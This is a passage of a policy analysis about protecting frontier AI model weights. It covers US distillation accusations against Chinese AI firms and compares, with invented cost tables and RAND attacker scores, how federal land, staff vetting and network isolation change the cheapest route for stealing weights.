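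Some details in the agencies' lists are hard to reconcile. The agencies name GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, while R1 had been public since January. Later updates to V3 might explain part of this, but R1 could not have been trained on the output of either model. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The main accusation still fits what the American companies had reported earlier, but these problems are a reason to treat the individual lists with caution.

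None of the six firms immediately answered requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and the foreign ministry dismissed them as smears, according to Stan (2026), *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

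China's commerce ministry gave the most detailed answer. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the U.S. claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American firms use too, and said some of those firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) noted that the reply came before planned AI talks between the two governments.

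The ministry had taken a similar line over the summer, when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. According to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, the ministry denied that any such distillation had happened and also argued that the practice is widespread in both countries. Both statements could be true, but the second doesn't support the first. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers also saw a lack of evidence for the American claim. The September advisory is more specific about Moonshot and names Claude Fable 5 as a major source for K3.

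The agencies advise developers to look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A developer that suspects the wrong customer, however, would be giving an honest user worse answers without telling them. The agencies also want model developers, cloud providers and resellers to share what they find, since a campaign spread over several providers may look harmless to each.

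Each cloud that sells a model can therefore give a rival another way to query it, even if the cloud holds no copy of the weights. Distillers can't query a model that a company keeps for in-house research, and such a model also has far fewer outside hosts.

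## Estimate how much the site raises an attacker's cost

After examining all five routes, an evaluator can combine the results using the earlier rule that the attacker's cost is the price of the cheapest open route. The prices below are invented and in millions of dollars. They are for attacks on a company with ordinary commercial security that moves its servers behind a well-guarded federal perimeter.

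| Route | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 5 | 5 |
| Another copy | 6 | 6 |
| Physical access | 8 | 80 |
| Remote intrusion | 10 | 10 |
| Supply chain | 30 | 30 |
| **Cheapest route** | **5** | **5** |

The perimeter makes a break-in ten times as expensive, but a thief can still bribe an employee for $5 million, so the weights are no safer than before.

### Which measures raise the minimum

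Suppose the company can also take three other measures. Strict staff controls raise the cost of the insider route from 5 to 25, deleting the outside copy removes the option of stealing it, and isolating the network raises the cost of remote intrusion from 10 to 50. The table shows the attacker's cheapest route for each combination of these measures, with and without the federal perimeter.

| Other measures in place | Without the perimeter | With the perimeter | Perimeter adds |
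|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Staff controls | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Copy deleted | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Network isolated | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Staff controls, network isolated | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Copy deleted, network isolated | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Staff controls, copy deleted | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| All three | 8 | 25 | 17 |

The perimeter raises an attacker's cost only after the company has both tightened its staff controls and deleted the outside copy, because recruiting an insider and stealing that copy were both cheaper than a break-in. For a company that has taken all three other measures, the perimeter raises the attacker's cost by $17 million. Any perimeter that raised the cost of a break-in to $25 million would have the same effect. Raising it further, to $80 million, adds nothing until the company also makes insiders harder to recruit.

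RAND's budget for a standard state operation (OC4) is up to $10 million, which covers the cheapest route in every case except the last row with the perimeter. Its budget for a top-priority state operation (OC5) is up to $1 billion, which covers any open route in the example.

### Where the simple rule goes wrong

Taking the minimum treats the routes as separate, but attackers combine them. Suppose that $7 million of the $10 million for remote intrusion goes on getting a working login. If an employee will sell a login for $1 million, the whole intrusion costs $4 million, which is less than any single route. Selling a password is also a much smaller step for an employee than stealing the weights. A better version of the rule adds up the steps along each possible path and takes the cheapest path:

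attacker's cost = min over all paths (sum of the costs of the steps)

The smallest of the five separate prices is therefore an upper limit on the true cost.

The $5 million insider price is also based on an outsider paying a bribe. An employee who wants the weights for his own business, as Linwei Ding wanted Google's chip designs, needs no bribe.

Attackers care about blame as well as money. If an attacker spends c, has a chance q of exposure and would lose L if exposed, the expected cost is:

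c + q × L

If exposure would cost a state the equivalent of $100 million through sanctions and retaliation, a break-in with a 50% chance of exposure has an expected cost of 8 + 50 = $58 million, even without the federal perimeter. A remote intrusion with a 5% chance of exposure has an expected cost of 10 + 5 = $15 million. A state that fears blame would probably avoid the break-in anyway, so the perimeter protects against an attack that state was unlikely to attempt. Blame matters much less to a criminal gang or a state already at war.

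*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) treats perfect security as impossible and recommends defenses good enough for the government to identify attackers, so that the threat of retaliation is credible. Harris and Harris's firm, Gladstone AI, advises the US government on AI security. A federal perimeter with good cameras could help identify burglars, but tracing a hacker depends on network records and intelligence work.

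Delay can also deter an attacker. An outbound limit of one megabit per second barely changes what an attacker spends, but it adds 93 days per terabyte. A state that wants this year's model may reject a cheap route that takes two years, such as having an agent apply for a job at the site.

Closing one route to the weights also changes how much the others cost an attacker. A state that can no longer break in physically may spend the money on hacking tools instead, which it can reuse cheaply. An evaluator should therefore redo the estimate after every major change to the site, and probably every year even without one, because AI keeps making remote intrusion cheaper.

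### RAND's scores for each attacker

Nobody has reliable prices for real attacks on AI companies. The best public substitute is a table in which RAND scored each of its 38 attack vectors for each class of attacker, based on its experts' opinions. A score of 1 means one operation has up to a 20% chance of succeeding, and each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%.

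An attack counts as a success if it makes real progress toward the weights, even if other steps remain. The scores assume the victim has only SL1 protection, the kind an average technology company has. Leading AI companies should be better protected.

The table below sorts the 38 vectors into the five routes. It gives the average score for OC4 and the highest score on each route, because an attacker can choose the easiest vector.

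| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Average for OC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access (9 vectors) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Remote intrusion (17) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Insiders (6) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Supply chain (5) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Another copy (1) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Physical access has the lowest average score for OC3, OC4 and OC5. RAND's experts rated break-ins and similar attacks as the hardest route on the whole, even against a company with no special protection. For OC5, all six insider vectors, including bribery, extortion and placing a job candidate, have the top score.

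The scores are also a good argument for government protection. Five of the nine physical vectors scored only 1 for crime syndicates (OC3), and the scores rise sharply for states. Evading access controls scores 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, and an armed break-in scores 1, 2 and 4. An ordinary guarded building may be enough against criminals, but a company that expects an attack by a determined state has more reason to want federal officers nearby. However, such a state scores 5 on every other route.

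A low score is weak protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%. RAND estimated that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

Some of RAND's scores are probably out of date. In 2024, RAND gave all attackers below OC4 a score of 1 for penetrating physical hardware security. A year later, academics showed how cheaply someone with direct access to a server can do it. The scores may therefore understate the importance of physical access, especially for companies that rely on confidential computing.

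### The routes at three kinds of site

RAND did not score federal sites, so the next table combines its scores with some judgment. Each entry is the weakest attacker with a score of at least 4, meaning a better than 60% chance of real progress, adjusted for the protection a site normally provides. Higher numbers in the table are better for the defender.

| Route | Leased federal parcel | Controlled laboratory area | Classified enclave |
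|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| Remote intrusion | OC2 | OC2, or OC3 if the laboratory runs the network | OC5 |
| Insiders | OC2 | OC2 | OC3 |
| Supply chain | OC3 | OC3 | OC5 |
| Another copy | OC4 | OC4 | OC4 |
| **Weakest route** | **OC2** | **OC2** | **OC3** |

**Leased federal parcel.** Every entry is RAND's result, unadjusted because the lease may add no protection. A syndicate has a good chance of planting a device in the building or getting malicious code in through a supplier. One capable professional can exploit software that the company has not updated, or trick an employee. The entries would be better for a tenant that negotiated a strict Security Plan.

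**Controlled laboratory area.** Staffed gates and bag searches should stop most syndicates from planting devices, so the entry for physical attacks rises to OC4. They don't stop an attacker from exploiting out-of-date software or tricking an employee in another city. If the laboratory runs the network and updates its software promptly, an attacker would more often need a flaw that nobody has fixed, and RAND gives OC3 a score of 4 for finding one. The entry for supply-chain attacks doesn't change because gate guards can't see altered firmware.

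A **classified enclave** protects weights mostly through its isolated network. RAND scored digital access to air-gapped networks at 2 for OC3 and OC4 and at 4 for OC5. The supply-chain entry is also OC5, because malicious code inside the enclave still has to get the weights out. It would be OC4 for sabotage, which doesn't require getting anything out. Alarms, hardened walls and a ban on personal devices justify OC5 for physical access, though an enclave in an ordinary office building may deserve less. The insider entry is only OC3 because OC3 includes employees acting alone, and Jack Teixeira leaked secrets from such a room despite his clearance. A two-person rule could raise the entry.

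**Another copy.** The entry is the same at all three sites because the site doesn't affect copies elsewhere. RAND's score assumes the attacker must first find a less secure copy. If the developer openly serves the same model from an ordinary data center, as OpenAI did with o3 while Los Alamos ran it on a classified network, the attacker can target that copy instead. That data center probably resembles the leased parcel, so the entry falls to OC2.

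### What the government alone contributes

A company with enough money can follow the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues on private land. Comparing such a site with a federal one shows what the government itself adds.

| What the government can add | Route it makes harder | Does it depend on federal land? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal trespass law and officers with arrest powers | Physical access | Mostly |
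| Airspace limits and defenses against drones | Physical access, and sabotage | Mostly |
| Background investigations and counterintelligence | Insiders | No |
| Secret warnings about suppliers | Supply chain | No |
| Encryptors certified for government secrets | Remote intrusion | No |
| Retaliation against a foreign state | All of them, through blame | No |

Only the first two rows depend much on the land, and both mainly concern the physical route. The others depend on an agreement with the government. Thiergart and colleagues name three possible ways to get help with vetting: classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new legal authority. A company could pursue any of these without building on government land.

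To extend the invented prices to this comparison, suppose the private SL5 site has no outside copies of the weights, and stealing them would cost $25 million through an insider, $30 million through the supply chain, $50 million by remote intrusion and $60 million by a break-in. Moving the site onto federal land raises the cost of a break-in to $80 million, but the cheapest route still costs $25 million. If the government instead vets the staff and warns the company about suppliers, raising the insider route to $40 million and the supply chain route to $45 million, the cheapest route costs $40 million, which is $15 million more than before.

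Federal land may still make government help easier to get, because a company in an industrial park might struggle to find the right office. But a company aiming for SL5 probably needs a relationship with the government wherever it builds.

### The case for government involvement

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. As Harris and Harris summarize it, he thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might well arrive before the end of the decade. He expected early demonstrations or disasters to alarm security agencies enough that they would consider drastic steps, from locking down the AI companies to nationalizing the research.

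Aschenbrenner wanted air-gapped data centers with physical protection like that of the most secure military bases, staff with security clearances, tight control over who can run code, and strict limits on outside software. Weights would be hard to steal from a site that met his whole list, but a leased parcel on a base provides none of these measures by default. His argument supports something like a classified enclave much better than it supports the leases now on offer.

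Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a working AI data center in November 2024 with former special forces operators. One of the operators estimated that a sabotage strike costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of the facility, which was worth about $2 billion. The site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris say that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack, and a company could install those on any land.

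They also argue that a government-backed project would need a new data center with security designed in from the start. Edouard Harris warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because nobody could upgrade them to the necessary level. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, also says in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that early work on security is simpler and more cost-effective. This is a good reason to add security requirements to the federal leases now, before construction starts, but it applies equally to new private sites.

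Gladstone AI's evidence has weaknesses, since many interviewees are anonymous and the public version omits many details. Insiders told the firm that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights, but no public evidence confirms this. Harris and Harris also think China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. If they are right, China already has access through staff or networks, and moving the servers to a secure site would achieve little until the companies removed that access.

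The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that AI companies underinvest in security because a company that slows down to protect itself may fall behind competitors. It proposes "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for AI campuses of at least five gigawatts, comparable to the output of several nuclear plants. In return, companies would have to invest in security strong enough to resist the most sophisticated attackers. Datta's *Compute in America* describes the same bargain as faster energy permits for companies that meet AI security standards.

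IFP also wants the government to help design and test secure data centers, give staff security clearances and protect supply chains. The incentive argument is probably the best one for involving the government, but it doesn't require federal land. IFP includes federal land partly because local authorities have less control there, which makes building faster, and it also considers retiring coal plants as sites. IFP says theft is less likely to succeed in the United States because American intelligence agencies can respond, but that applies equally to private American sites.

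The bargain also depends on the government enforcing its side. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure (Federal Register, 2025) put national security first among its five principles, but IFP judged its security requirements insufficient. DOE's later request at Oak Ridge gave security little weight in choosing a bidder.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and companies form a partnership to train the most advanced models at a few facilities with extensive security controls. Training in fewer places would reduce the number of copies of the weights, which leasing government land alone does not do. The benefit would shrink once the partners started serving the models to the public from other data centers.

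### The doubters

Many people who study the leases treat them mainly as a way to get power and permits. Bazilian and Owens (2026) conclude in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test* that a federal site removes one bottleneck but leaves leasing, environmental review, power, financing and construction to be solved. Nancy Morgan, a former chief data officer of the US intelligence community, told Academy Securities, an investment bank, that power, water, fiber, environmental rules and the host's mission all have to fit. According to CoStar, which covers commercial real estate, she said national security concerns "further complicate the calculus". Despite her intelligence background, she described security there as a difficulty of federal land rather than an advantage.

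Supporters and critics of the program often both focus on energy. Anthropic called for faster permits and large amounts of energy at specific training sites. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, proposes rules on electricity costs and renewable energy in *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*. An article in C3 News Magazine argues that on DOE land, other priorities should be "subsidiary to speed-to-power".

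Another article in C3 News Magazine calls military bases and national laboratories "secure spaces" that are protected from vandalism or terrorism and have the security that data centers need. That may be fair for a building inside the gate. But protection against vandals and terrorists, who want to cause damage, is little evidence of protection against someone who wants to copy the weights without anyone noticing.

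RAND's work gives good support to the view that network and staff controls matter more. Its experts agreed overwhelmingly that companies should prioritize confidential computing and solid basic security systems throughout the company. They also generally agreed that insiders are a major risk. They disagreed about a great deal else, including whether companies must cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen, and whether limits on outbound data work without disrupting normal use. SL5 requires eight independent layers of security, so even an excellent perimeter would meet only part of the requirement. In later work on research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated attacks through people highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to top state operations.

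Still, skeptics can underrate guards. Confidential computing, one of RAND's two agreed priorities, currently depends on keeping unauthorized people away from the servers, which guarded rooms can do on any land.

Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify what will run at the site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) asks which assets and workloads can go where, and under what conditions. It is about foreign sites, but the question also applies to domestic ones. A federal perimeter may add a lot of protection to a campus for in-house research, which can close off the easier ways to steal the weights, but probably little to one that serves the public.

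DOE could try IFP's bargain in the leases it is preparing for Paducah and Portsmouth. It can still make land and access to power conditional on a named security standard that covers both the tenant and its customers. It will have much less leverage after it signs.
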